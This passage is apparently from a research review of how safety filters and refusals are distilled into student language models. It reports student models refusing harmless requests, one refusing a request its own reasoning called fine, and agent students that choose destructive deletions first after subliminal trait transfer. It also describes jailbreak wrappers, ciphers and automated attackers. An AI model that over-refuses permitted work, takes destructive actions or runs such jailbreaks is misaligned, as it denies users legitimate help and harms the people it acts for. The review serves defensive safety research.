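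They also compared two larger versions of these teachers across five distillation methods. The Gowal version scored 66.1% under attack, with an average entropy of 0.059 on unlearnable images, and its students averaged 40.68% under attack. The Chen version scored 57.7%, with an average entropy of 1.882, and its students averaged 50.59%. Across a wider set of 19 teachers, a teacher's entropy on unlearnable images predicted its students' robustness well, while its own robustness was negatively correlated with theirs.

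The first paper plays down the size gap between teacher and student, while the second blames the student's limited capacity. Both can be right if the problem is the teacher's confidence on inputs where the student can't match it, which depends only partly on the teacher's size. The student's size still matters. In *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026), accuracy under attack rose from 44.3% to 53.5% as the student grew from 1 million to 21 million parameters.

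A safety filter could cause the same problem. Suppose it recognizes a dangerous request written in a cipher and scores it 0.99, but the student can't read the cipher. Training the student to refuse such requests with near certainty may teach it to refuse everything in cipher, or to memorize incidental details of the prompts. Lee and Chung's remedy would be to make the label less certain, but this is more harmful for refusals than for photographs, because a student that refuses with a probability of 0.5 answers the dangerous request half the time.

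### Proofs of robustness

A student that withstands every known attack may still fail against a new one. A certificate gives a stronger guarantee by proving that no change within the limit ε can alter the answer. One way to obtain a certificate is to pass ranges of values through the network instead of single values. If the predicted class's score is 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, the score must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. If no other class can score above 0.4, the answer cannot change.

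Melis and colleagues combined this with robust distillation in the loss

(1 − α) · KL( p(· | x) ‖ q(· | x + δ) ) + α · (loss computed from the worst values in the ranges)

where α sets the balance between the two. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, a verification program could certify the student's answers on 65.08% of test images, compared with 64.60% for the best earlier method. With ε = 8/255, the figure was 35.84%, although a specialized architecture had reached 40.39%.

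The teachers had almost no certified accuracy to pass on. The verification program could not certify any of the first ten images it tried within the time limit, so the student's certificates must come from the second term of the loss. As with the robots' safety filters, a guarantee for the student requires a proof about the student itself. Gaining the certificates also lowered accuracy on unaltered images, which at ε = 8/255 was 53.69% for the student and 73.55% for the teacher.

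### From pixels to prompts

None of these experiments used a language model, and jailbreaks differ from pixel changes in important ways. A limit of 8/255 defines exactly which changes an attacker may make to a picture, and those changes nearly always leave its content the same. A jailbreak may turn a question into a story, a cipher or a piece of code, and no numerical limit defines which rewrites are allowed. Rewording can also change what the user is asking for, which may change the right answer. Text consists of separate tokens, so a training program can't improve an attack by taking small steps along a gradient, as it can with pixels. Certificates like those just described have no obvious counterpart for rewording.

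The basic objective does carry over. Let x be a plainly worded request, v(x) the filter's verdict on it, and A(x) a set of rewrites that ask for the same thing. Robust distillation for refusals would then be

minimise over the student: E [ max over x′ in A(x) of d( v(x), student's response to x′ ) ]

where d is small when the student refuses what the filter blocks and answers what it passes. Ordinary distillation on plain requests compares the two only at x′ = x, and the student that fell to 0.52% shows how badly that can turn out. To pass on resistance reliably, the distillation data must therefore include attacked prompts.

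The developer should also aim the attacks at the student. Robust distillation finds a new perturbation δ for each batch of images because old attacks stop working as the student changes. For text, an automated attacker such as TAP could rewrite requests until the current student answers them. The developer could then add the successful rewrites to the training data and repeat the search. Using a fixed list of published jailbreaks would take less work, but it would miss weaknesses that only this student has.

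Filters such as Llama Guard 3 catch far more blunt requests than indirect ones. If the developer labels an indirect request with the filter's verdict on the blunt version, the student can learn to refuse requests that the filter itself would miss. The data would also need harmless requests rewritten in the same ways, or the student may learn to refuse requests because of their style, as Karne's retrained filter did.

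Even then, the student has trained only against attacks that the search can find. Lee and Chung's 2025 study also tested students of the Gowal teacher on six kinds of attack absent from their training. The student with entropy weights fell from 50.4% to 27.2%, and one trained with Goldblum and colleagues' method fell from 40.8% to 18.3%. Some of the new attacks allowed larger changes, so part of the drop reflects their greater difficulty. But a paraphrase and a cipher have less in common than two ways of altering pixels. When Anthropic fine-tuned a model on successful jailbreaks in early attempts, its resistance also carried over poorly from attacks in text to attacks in code.

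## What happens when refusals are distilled into language models?

Several studies have trained language models on refusals, or on the reasoning behind them, with conflicting results on whether the students end up safer. In most of these studies, the teacher is another language model or the student itself with extra instructions, so they are better evidence about distilling safe behaviour in general than about distilling a filter.

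### Students that became less safe

Models that refuse a harmful request in English often answer it in another language. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this with distillation in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. Their teacher was OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini. They gave it 28,190 harmful or sensitive prompts in ten languages, then trained three smaller student models to reproduce its answers. OpenAI doesn't release o1-mini's token probabilities, so the students learned from the text alone. They were fine-tuned with LoRA, which saves compute by freezing each weight matrix W and learning a small correction BA, the product of two thin matrices.

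The test was MultiJail, a set of 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages. GPT-4o labeled each answer safe, unsafe or invalid, where invalid means incoherent or irrelevant. It was slightly stricter than human raters, labeling 150 of 300 answers unsafe compared with their 136. The table shows attack success rates. Its last three columns group languages by how much text exists in them. Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese have the most, followed by Arabic, Korean and Thai, then Bengali, Swahili and Javanese.

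| Model | All languages | Most text | Medium | Least text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (teacher) | 3.1% | 2.6% | 2.8% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, before | 12.5% | 8.6% | 10.2% | 20.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, after | 13.9% | 9.2% | 13.8% | 20.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, before | 5.0% | 2.9% | 5.6% | 7.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, after | 21.6% | 16.9% | 24.2% | 25.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 5.7% | 2.7% | 6.1% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 8.3% | 4.4% | 7.9% | 14.1% |

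The teacher was safer than any of the three students, yet all of them did worse after learning from it. Llama's change was within the noise. Its share of unsafe answers averaged about 12.4% over four training runs, almost exactly where it started, although its share of safe answers fell from 77.3% to 73.4% because more answers became invalid. The unsafe share rose consistently across five runs each for Gemma and Qwen, to averages of 19.7% and 8.6%.

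Attack success also rose in larger models, from 3.2% to 11.6% for a Llama model with 13 billion parameters, from 4.8% to 11.6% for a 12-billion Gemma, and from 6.9% to 7.7% for a 14-billion Qwen, so small size doesn't explain the damage. LoRA doesn't explain it either, since updating all of Gemma-2-2B's weights gave an attack success rate of 19.8%.

Six of the test languages (Italian, Vietnamese, Korean, Thai, Swahili and Javanese) were absent from the training prompts. Each group in the table mixes one training language with two new ones, so the table can't show how much worse the students did on new languages. Zhang and colleagues look most closely at Swahili and Javanese, where training had opposite effects on the safety of two students, Qwen and Llama. Before training, 87% of Qwen's answers in Swahili were invalid. Training made its answers in both languages more coherent, but also more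 often unsafe. Llama's attack success rate fell by about 3 points in both languages, and safe answers replaced half of its invalid answers in Javanese. A model that barely understands a language is safe in it by accident, because its answers are often incoherent, and distillation can remove that protection without providing a better one.

### The teacher's nuanced answers

The results depended heavily on the kind of answer the teacher gave. Zhang and colleagues had another model sort o1-mini's answers, and it classed 57.2% as simple refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" answers, which are safe but discuss the sensitive subject at length. The remaining 9.7% were neither and included irrelevant answers and outright compliance.

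One prompt asked whether Hitler had some good ideas. The teacher mentioned motorways and employment, then explained why they are inseparable from a genocidal regime. The trained Gemma student began with a similar condemnation but then listed nationalism, anti-communism and anti-Semitism as ideas he had supported. It had learned the form of a nuanced answer without the judgement that kept the teacher's answer safe.

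When the students trained only on the simple refusals, attack success fell to 5.9% for Llama and 4.0% for Qwen, both below their original rates. Gemma's rate was 12.0%, down from 21.6% but still more than twice its original rate. This is the study's most useful result, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the boundary answers, because the same step also removed the answers classed as neither, some of which may have been harmful.

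Zhang and colleagues suggest two further causes. The first is that students amplify their teacher's weaknesses. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) gives this some support, finding that distillation disproportionately passes on a teacher's mistakes, and that this effect grows as the student relies more on the teacher. The second is that narrow training makes the students forget what they had learned before, including their safety training. Consistent with this, all three students also got worse at school mathematics. But Llama and Qwen lost about as much mathematical skill when they trained on simple refusals and became safer, so general forgetting can't be the whole explanation.

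### Refusals can wear away during harmless training

Forgetting is easier to see when the training data contain nothing about safety. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled larger models into smaller ones from the same families on about 15,000 harmless instructions. Half of the loss came from reference answers and half from the KL divergence between teacher and student. The students could already refuse harmful requests before distillation, and the experiment measured how much of that ability they kept.

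It also varied the prompt template, the text that software wraps around each message to mark where the user's and the model's turns begin. Some students were trained with their usual chat template and others on plain text. All of them were then tested on harmful requests in the chat template, as they would be used in a product. The table gives attack success rates on two benchmarks of harmful requests.

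| Student | HarmBench: before | HarmBench: plain text | HarmBench: chat template | SORRY-Bench: before | SORRY-Bench: plain text | SORRY-Bench: chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |

Training with the chat template made every student more willing to answer harmful requests. Training on plain text weakened safety much less, except for Llama on HarmBench, but it also improved the students' usefulness less.

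Budathoki and colleagues looked for the cause in the students' activations. They computed a "refusal direction", the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and compared it before and after distillation. A cosine similarity of 1 means the direction did not change. For Gemma, the similarity was 0.99 after plain-text training and 0.53 after training with the template. Training with the template also halved the separation between harmful and harmless prompts.

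They attribute the damage mainly to the template on the student's side, but their own figures fit that account poorly. When only the teacher or only the student used the template, attack success rose by no more than 2.3 points in the two families they tested. All the large increases came when both used the same format, even when that format was plain text, as with Llama on HarmBench.

Training on plain text also preserved the students' refusals less well than the table suggests. When the harmful requests were given without the template, the Gemma student trained on plain text answered 41.0% of SORRY-Bench, compared with 19.9% for the original model. Its refusals had survived mostly with the template, which the training had not used, and anyone who runs the weights can choose the format. A developer who distils a filter into a model and later trains the model for something else therefore needs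 to test the refusals again, in more than one format.

### Students that became safer

*Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) got better results with a form of context distillation. A model first reads a small set of harmful and harmless prompts and writes a guideline for telling them apart. It applies the guideline to new prompts, then revises it based on which harmful prompts it answered and which harmless ones it refused. After four rounds, it keeps the version that scored best.

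The model then answers prompts with the guideline included, and a simple rule keeps only answers that refuse a harmful prompt or comply with a harmless one. Finally, the model trains on those answers without the guideline in the prompt. The main version used only 200 harmful and 200 harmless examples. The table shows the results on WildJailbreak, which contains jailbreaks and harmless prompts that resemble them.

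| Model | Version | Harmful prompts handled safely | Harmless prompts not over-refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 48.6% | 96.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Guideline in prompt | 95.7% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Guideline trained in | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | Original | 52.4% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | Guideline in prompt | 92.4% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | Guideline trained in | 94.3% | 80.9% |

Most of the safety carried over to the students, and the 14B student was slightly safer than its teacher. But the 14B model wrongly refused about 19% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones after the guideline was trained in, up from about 4% when the guideline was in its context. In one case, the 8B student concluded in its written reasoning that a request was fine but refused it anyway. Training on more examples made the students safer, but over-refusal rose sharply beyond 150 to 200 examples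 of each kind.

The improvement partly carried over to prompts from other sources. On MaliciousEducator, a set of harmful requests disguised as teaching material, safe handling rose from 7% to 78% for the 8B model and from 2% to 87% for the 14B model. On HarmBench, attack success fell from 63% to 41% for the 8B model and from 60% to 33% for the 14B model.

Wang and colleagues then attacked the students with two programs that rewrote each prompt in response to the model's answers, making about 12 attempts per request. One searched over readable jailbreak wrappers, and the other over text added to the end of the request. Training cut the wrapper attack's success rate from 76% to 51% against the 8B model and from 54% to 28% against the 14B model. It cut the added-text attack's rate from 84% to 58% and from 82% to 58%, respectively. These are real gains, but both attacks still succeeded often.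 Adding a second stage of training, on pairs of better and worse answers, made the wrapper attack less successful against the 8B student but more successful against the 14B student, at 51% compared with 28% without it. The reported attacks did not include the model with the guideline in its prompt, so it is unclear whether resistance to attack carried over as well as ordinary behaviour did.

### Making the model repeat its own refusal

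A model may refuse a plain request and then comply when a jailbreak surrounds it. In that case it already has the right answer, and training can attach that answer to the jailbreak too. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, did this with the loss

−log q( y_plain | x_wrapped )

where y_plain is the model's own refusal of the plain request and x_wrapped is the same request inside a jailbreak. This is close to robust distillation, with jailbreaks in place of altered pixels. In one of their jailbreaks, the prompt tells the model to play a cocky expert who never declines a challenge. The model learns to respond to it as it would to the bare question about making a drug.

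They collected between 830 and 1,330 such pairs for each model. In each pair, the model had refused the plain request but answered the wrapped one. They tested the models on a mix of familiar and new jailbreaks. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack success rate on ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests, fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. The four Gemma models they trained, from 2 to 27 billion parameters, also became safer.

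After training, Gemini also refused many more harmless prompts that looked harmful, answering only 75.5% of them. A second version of the training, which made the model's activations on the wrapped prompt match those on the plain one, left that figure at 88.3% but stopped far fewer attacks. Averaged over two test sets, 38.1% of jailbreaks succeeded against the second version, compared with 5.7% against the first. Irpan and colleagues left out the harmless prompts resembling harmful ones that developers normally add to such training, and expect that including them would reduce over-refusal.

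Consistency training spreads refusals the model already has. If the model answers a dangerous question when asked plainly, the method has no refusal to copy and can make the model consistently unsafe. A filter that recognizes the plain question could label it as one to refuse, but Irpan and colleagues did not test this.

### Safety without any harmful examples

Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, first tried training on refused requests and successful jailbreaks, but found that this generalized poorly to new jailbreaks. They then dropped the harmful requests altogether and started from the long document in which Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave. Anthropic calls this document a constitution, though it is different from the lists of permitted and forbidden content behind its classifiers. Claude Opus 5 turned the constitution into about 18,000 documents,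 including stories about a well-behaved AI and conversations in which an assistant gives difficult advice.

A small LoRA correction trained on these documents learns the values in them, but also their style. To remove the style, Lowet and Kurzeja trained a second correction on similar documents about careful work, with no ethical content, and subtracted it. The final weights are

W + α · (B_C A_C − B_K A_K)

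where C stands for the constitution and K for the control documents. The strength α can change at deployment, so the adapter sits somewhere between built-in safety and a separate component.

The main tests used Qwen3.5-4B. On single prompts, the adapters defended against attacks about as well as a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer puts before the conversation. Lowet and Kurzeja then inserted long passages from public-domain books between the system prompt and the attack. The system prompt's benefit faded, and with enough text the model did worse than one with no safety instructions. The adapters remained effective, probably because they act on every token and don't depend on the model attending to instructions far back in the text.

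The adapters also helped the model withstand attacks that build up to a harmful request over several messages. They raised the share of these attacks it withstood by about 30 points, compared with about 15 when the control was not subtracted. But they also raised the share of harmless prompts the model refused by 10 to 18 points and made it somewhat worse at coding and using tools. Gains in three other model families were smaller and less consistent. Lowet and Kurzeja did not test attackers who can see the adapter's weights and optimize against them.

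This is unusually good generalization, since the training documents looked nothing like the attacks. But the students learned broad values, and a filter that blocks only chemical weapons is much narrower. Stories about a considerate AI may not teach a model exactly what such a filter blocks.

### A filter in the training loop

The experiment in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) comes closest of these to training a filter's judgement into a model. In deliberative alignment, a reasoning model is given a prompt and a written safety policy, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. A student model then learns to produce the same reasoning and answer without the policy. Pathmanathan and Huang used Llama Guard 3 to filter out unsafe examples, and used its verdicts as the reward in a later stage of reinforcement learning.

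Researchers paired seven teacher models with six student models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Larger teachers gave safer answers on the training prompts, but their students weren't reliably safer. The teacher's size affected students' other abilities more than their safety. With a very small teacher, the 14-billion-parameter student's general performance fell by about half.

The students' failures were often inconsistent. Pathmanathan and Huang drew eight answers to each harmful prompt, and a large share of the prompts that produced an unsafe answer still produced safe ones more than half the time. The unsafe answers were also closer to what the student would have written before training, as measured by the KL divergence between the trained student and its original version, averaged over the tokens of an answer. Distillation seems to have added a new way of responding without fully replacing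 the old one.

From eight draft answers, the researchers picked the one whose internal activations were least like the original model's. This cut attack success by an average of 28%, 31% and 35% on three sets of jailbreaks, and the benefit remained after reinforcement learning. However, the method requires eight drafts and a copy of the original model at deployment, so it brings back the kind of separate check that distillation was supposed to replace.

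The tests are limited as a comparison of a student with its filter because Llama Guard 3 selected the training data, supplied the reward and judged the final answers. If the student learned to write harmful answers that Llama Guard 3 misses, the tests would count them as safe. Karne's results on softly worded requests suggest that Llama Guard 3 may miss a lot.

### Other traits that come along

Effects like subliminal learning can also change how a student weighs harm. In Tang and Yen (2026), *Imprinting*, the teachers were versions of one model that differed in how readily they accepted harm to people for a business goal. Tang and Yen had the teachers answer science and knowledge questions, kept only the questions that every teacher could answer correctly, and trained students from other model families on the answers.

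A student based on Qwen2.5-7B avoided the harmful option in 31% of test scenarios when its teacher was harm-accepting, 46% when its teacher was unmodified, and 59% when its teacher was harm-avoiding. A second family of teachers gave weaker and less regular results. Scores on refusal benchmarks showed no consistent pattern for either family, so a developer who tested only refusals would have missed the change.

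About 2% of the tokens, those where the two teachers would have chosen different words, carried part of the signal. Leaving these tokens out of training shrank the gap between the students by 29% for one model and 59% for another. Having a different model rewrite the answers did not remove the signal. The trait also transferred through on-policy distillation, where the teacher writes no text.

Later safety training did not reliably repair the students. Supervised training on a standard safety data set made them much less safe. On HarmBench, the success rate of attacks on one Qwen student rose from 21% to 60%. Training on pairs of better and worse answers made the students safer, but those of the harm-accepting teacher remained less cautious than the others.

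Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, found a similar problem in agents that act through software tools. They trained a teacher to delete files and accounts, had it write plans for harmless tasks, and discarded every plan that contained a word or tool related to deletion. Students trained on the remaining plans chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

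Some of that increase came from the format of the plans, which taught students to act without investigating. In a simulation where agents could look before acting, 33.9% of the student's attempts ended with something destroyed, compared with 11.2% for a student whose teacher had learned reversible actions in the same format. The result varied a lot between training runs, from 8.8% to 59.8% in the first test. Adding a language model to inspect the plans didn't help, as it removed only one of 1,200.

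*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) reports that weakened safety can pass from teacher to student through harmless data, and recommends testing the student with attacks even when its training data look clean. The same caution applies when the teacher is a model with a filter, because the filter checks one text at a time, while a trait like weakened safety is spread thinly over thousands of texts that each look acceptable.

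### Why the results differ

The studies differ in almost every respect, as the table shows. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Study | What the student learned from | Student size | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | o1-mini's answers to harmful prompts | 2–14 | Harmful prompts in ten languages | Mostly less safe, but two of three safer with simple refusals only |
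| Budathoki and colleagues | Larger models on harmless tasks | 2–3 | Harmful requests | Mostly less safe |
| Wang and colleagues | Its own answers with a guideline | 8–14 | Fixed and adaptive jailbreaks | Safer, more over-refusal |
| Irpan and colleagues | Its own refusals of plain requests | 2–27, and Gemini | Familiar and new jailbreaks | Safer, more over-refusal |
| Lowet and Kurzeja | Documents based on a constitution | about 4–8 | Jailbreaks, long contexts | Safer, more over-refusal |
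| Pathmanathan and Huang | Other models' reasoning, screened by a filter | 0.5–14 | Jailbreaks | Depends on teacher, failures remain |
| Tang and Yen | Science answers from altered teachers | 7–8 | Choices between a goal and harm | Follows the teacher |
| Dang and colleagues | Screened plans from a destructive teacher | 3–32 | Ambiguous tasks | Less safe |

The best-supported explanation is the quality of the training answers. Zhang and colleagues trained their students on everything o1-mini wrote. When they kept only the simple refusals, two of the three students ended up safer than before training instead of less safe. Wang and colleagues kept only answers that made the right decision, and Irpan and colleagues kept only prompts that the model had refused when they were written in plain form.

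It may also help if the student writes its own training answers, because training then needs to change little besides whether the model refuses. Gemma-2-2B became much less safe when it imitated o1-mini and safer when it imitated its own refusals. But Irpan and colleagues also trained newer models on refusals from older ones, and those students became safer too, so an outside teacher is not enough on its own to make a student less safe.

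Differences between the tests are a more plausible source of the disagreement than a lack of room to improve. Wang and colleagues trained and tested on jailbreaks, as did Irpan and colleagues, while Zhang and colleagues tested mostly in languages their students had never trained on. Zhang and colleagues' students, Gemma and Qwen, already failed on only about 5% of the test prompts, but Wang and colleagues' training lowered Qwen3-8B's failure rate from a similar 5.4% to 0.3% on one of their jailbreak sets.

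The training method explains less, since supervised training worked well for Wang and colleagues but badly for Tang and Yen, whose student models improved when trained on preference pairs instead.

None of these studies trains a model on the verdicts of a filter that already guards it and then tests both on the same unfamiliar inputs, though such a study may exist. Pathmanathan and Huang trained on a filter's verdicts but did not compare the student with the original model behind that filter. Ball and Haupt trained models to work alongside a filter, not to replace it. Wang and colleagues come closest to comparing teacher and student, because they tested the same model with the guideline in its prompt and in its weights, but their teacher was a set of written instructions rather than a filter. A direct test would also need a judge other than the filter.

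## Does the student keep the filter's confidence and its adjustable threshold?

A student could refuse exactly the requests its filter blocks and still lack a score like the filter's, which an operator can read and act on.

### What an operator does with a score

Suppose a service receives one million harmless requests, and its filter has a false-positive rate of 1%. The filter wrongly blocks 10,000 of them. If the operator raises the threshold until the rate is 0.1%, the filter wrongly blocks only 1,000, but harmful requests that score between the old and new thresholds now pass.

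The size of the difference depends on how well the filter separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The table assumes that each group's scores follow a bell curve, with the two averages three standard deviations apart for a weak filter and five for a strong one.

| False-positive rate | Wrongly blocked, of 1,000,000 harmless | Weak filter: missed, of 1,000 harmful | Strong filter: missed, of 1,000 harmful |
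|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 250 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 536 | 28 |

The operator can reverse the change at once, for example during a wave of attacks, without retraining. The score also makes a second check practical, because only uncertain cases need it. The system could pass everything below 0.2, block everything above 0.8, and send the rest to a slower classifier or a person. Anthropic uses its probe and full classifier in a similar way.

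To set a threshold from a measured false-positive rate, the operator only needs the filter to rank requests in the right order. Calibration matters when the operator wants to weigh costs. If t is the true probability of harm, blocking is the better choice when

t · (cost of a missed harm) > (1 − t) · (cost of a wrongful block)

If missing a harm is 99 times as bad as wrongly blocking a harmless exchange, the filter should block when the probability of harm is above 0.01. A filter that estimates 0.001 when the true probability is 0.02 would then let through exchanges that the operator wants to block.

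Filters are often poorly calibrated. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports that nine guard models tended to be overconfident across 12 benchmarks, with significant miscalibration under jailbreak attacks. Temperature scaling helped. It divides the raw score by a constant, as Hinton and colleagues did. Halving the raw score, for instance, lowers a confidence of 0.98 to 0.875 and leaves the ranking unchanged.

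What a calibrated score means also depends on how common harmful exchanges are. On a test set where half the exchanges are harmful, a score of 0.8 means the odds that an exchange is harmful are 4 to 1. If only one exchange in 1,000 is harmful, the same evidence gives odds of 4 to 999, a probability of about 0.4%. An operator can correct a filter's scores for this with a formula, but a student that has learned to refuse at the old odds needs new training.

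Correcting the filter's scores before distillation may be worthwhile. In *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) trained two small image classifiers with 17 different teachers. The teacher's calibration error explained 90% to 92% of the variation in the students' accuracy, while the teacher's accuracy explained only 56% to 68%. Softening overconfident teachers with temperature scaling raised students' accuracy by 0.1 to 1 point in six pairs of networks. However, these accuracy gains don't show that the students became better calibrated.

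### A refusal rate is not a score

A model that writes its own refusals has no control as direct as a filter's threshold. The developer can change the model's instructions or retrain it, then measure again how many harmless requests it refuses. Lowet and Kurzeja's adapters have an adjustable strength, which is closer to a threshold, but adjusting it affects everything the model writes.

An operator with access to the token probabilities could add up the probabilities of openings such as "I can't" and "Sorry" and put a threshold on the total. This would miss refusals that come later in an answer. The total also reflects how likely the student is to refuse, whereas a filter's score estimates how likely harm is. If the policy is to refuse anything with at least a 20% risk of harm, a good student's probability of refusing a request with a 30% risk should be close to 1. The operator therefore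 can't use the student's refusal rate to identify which cases were close.

Training the student to refuse at a rate equal to the filter's score would preserve the score, but it would make the student easy to bypass. If the student refuses a request 80% of the time, a user who asks ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one answer.

### Learning from all the probabilities or only the top choice

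Whether a student's probabilities are calibrated depends heavily on what it learns from. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a study mainly about how a student's performance depends on its size, data and teacher, tested this on language models that predict the next token. They sorted predictions into 21 bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

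ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) · | accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin |

The teachers were well calibrated, with calibration errors of 0.4% to 0.6%. Students with 198 million parameters that learned from a teacher's full distribution were also well calibrated against real text. Students that learned only from the teacher's top choice were overconfident. If a sentence continues with "blue" 60% of the time and "grey" 40% of the time, the top choice is always "blue", so the student learns to give "blue" a probability near 100%.

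More training made the difference larger. When Busbridge and colleagues increased the training text from about 4 billion tokens to 128 billion, calibration improved for students trained on the teacher's full distribution and got worse for those trained only on its top choice.

The top-choice students were, however, well calibrated as predictors of the teacher's top choice. The same can happen with a filter. Suppose a calibrated filter scores 100 similar exchanges at 0.6 and blocks them all. A student that learns from the verdicts will be nearly certain, correctly, that the filter blocks such exchanges, even though only 60 of them are harmful.

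A student can also be well calibrated on tokens overall but poorly calibrated on whether to refuse, because most tokens in an answer have nothing to do with refusing. If one token in 1,000 decides between refusing and answering, and the student's probability is off by 0.5 at every such token, this adds at most 0.05 percentage points to the average error. A developer therefore has to test refusals separately, by sampling many answers to each request and comparing the refusal rate with what the policy requires.

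A related problem arises with AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibration at each step does not imply calibration for the whole task, because errors at different steps are correlated. If each of ten steps succeeds 90% of the time, the whole task succeeds 35% of the time when failures are independent, but 90% of the time when all ten steps always fail together. In both cases, 90% confidence in each step is correct. Similarly, each token in a long answer can look reasonable while the whole answer is harmful.

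### When the teacher has seen more than the student

An output filter reads a draft before scoring it, but the student has to choose its first word from the prompt alone. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) study a similar mismatch in *The Illusion of Certainty*. The same model serves as teacher and student, but the teacher also receives extra material such as a correct solution. The student learns to match the teacher's tokens, including a closing statement of confidence. The teacher's confidence comes from having the solution, but the student learns to express the same confidence without it.

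In one experiment with Qwen3-8B, distillation raised accuracy on science questions from 31% to 49% and average stated confidence from 90% to 97%. Zhang, Peng and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to distillation, but the model was already overconfident. Its stated confidence exceeded its accuracy by 59 points before distillation and by 48 points after.

They also prove a limit on what the student can learn. Under squared error, its best estimate of the teacher's confidence is the average over everything the teacher might have seen. The remaining error is the variance of the teacher's confidence for a given prompt, and longer training can't remove it. If the filter would score 30% of drafts for a prompt at nearly 1 and the others at nearly 0, the student's best estimate before writing anything is 0.3, and the remaining error is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21.

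Their remedy is to have the student answer each question several times and use the share of correct answers as the stated confidence in the training text. This cut the gap on science questions from 48 points of overconfidence to 12 points of underconfidence, with about the same accuracy. A developer could train a student the same way to state how often the filter blocks its drafts, but the experiments covered only science questions and tool use.

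On-policy distillation can also be slow to correct a student that is already confident. Take a choice between refusing and answering, with the student's probability of refusing at q and the teacher's at p. When the teacher's distribution comes first in the KL loss, the push on the student's raw score is q − p, as in robust distillation. When the student's comes first, it is

q · (1 − q) · [ ln( q/(1 − q) ) − ln( p/(1 − p) ) ]

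If the teacher refuses half the time and the student 99% of the time, the push is 0.49 with the teacher first and 0.045 with the student first. If the student refuses 99.9% of the time, the student-first push drops to 0.007, even though the student is further from the teacher. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, prove that the student-first push can vanish while the two models are still far apart. Cao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation*, find the same weakness in the common version that uses only the tokens the student writes. They avoid much of it by directly matching the two models' probabilities for each of those tokens.

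### Narrower students that still differ

A developer who distils the same filter twice will get two different students. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, distinguish the spread of a single student's answers from the differences between separately trained students. Ideally, each student's answers would have the same spread as the teacher's, and the students would not differ from one another.

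One study distilled GPT-2, an old, small language model, into ten smaller students on biomedical questions, with one sampled answer per question. Each student's answers varied less than the teacher's, but the students still differed from one another. Small random changes to their starting weights made them differ much more. For refusals, this means a safety test of one student is weak evidence about another, even when both learned from the same filter.

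The narrowing did not appear in every experiment. When all the students started from the same weights and learned from the same answers, their spread was about the same as the teacher's. Small classifiers of handwritten digits also kept the teacher's uncertainty, although they had learned only from its top choices. This was probably because the teacher was rarely uncertain about a digit, so its top choices left out little information.

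The simplest remedy is to collect several answers from the teacher for each prompt. If a teacher refuses a request 55% of the time, the share of refusals among 25 answers will typically be within about 10 percentage points of that rate.

Cui and Pei go further with variance-weighting, which combines the teacher's average with the student's own estimate and gives more weight to whichever varies less:

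teacher's weight = (1/σ_T²) / (1/σ_T² + 1/σ_S²)

where σ_T² and σ_S² are the variances of the teacher's and student's estimates. If the teacher's variance is 4 and the student's is 1, the teacher gets a weight of 0.2.

With five teacher answers per question, the method raised the R² between the student's variability and the teacher's from 0.07 to 0.15, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is still weak, and a model fine-tuned without distillation also reached 0.15. The differences between students shrank in simpler models but not in language models.

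Results are better for classifiers. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk, 2025) used a teacher that runs each text through a language model with many different prompts and combines the results. The student needs only one pass, which made it 11 to 36 times faster. One version of the student outputs evidence for each class instead of a single probability. Evidence of 9 to 1 and of 90 to 10 both give a probability of 0.9, but the second estimate is much more certain. This would help a filter distinguish a familiar borderline request from one unlike anything in its training data, and both might deserve a second check for different reasons.

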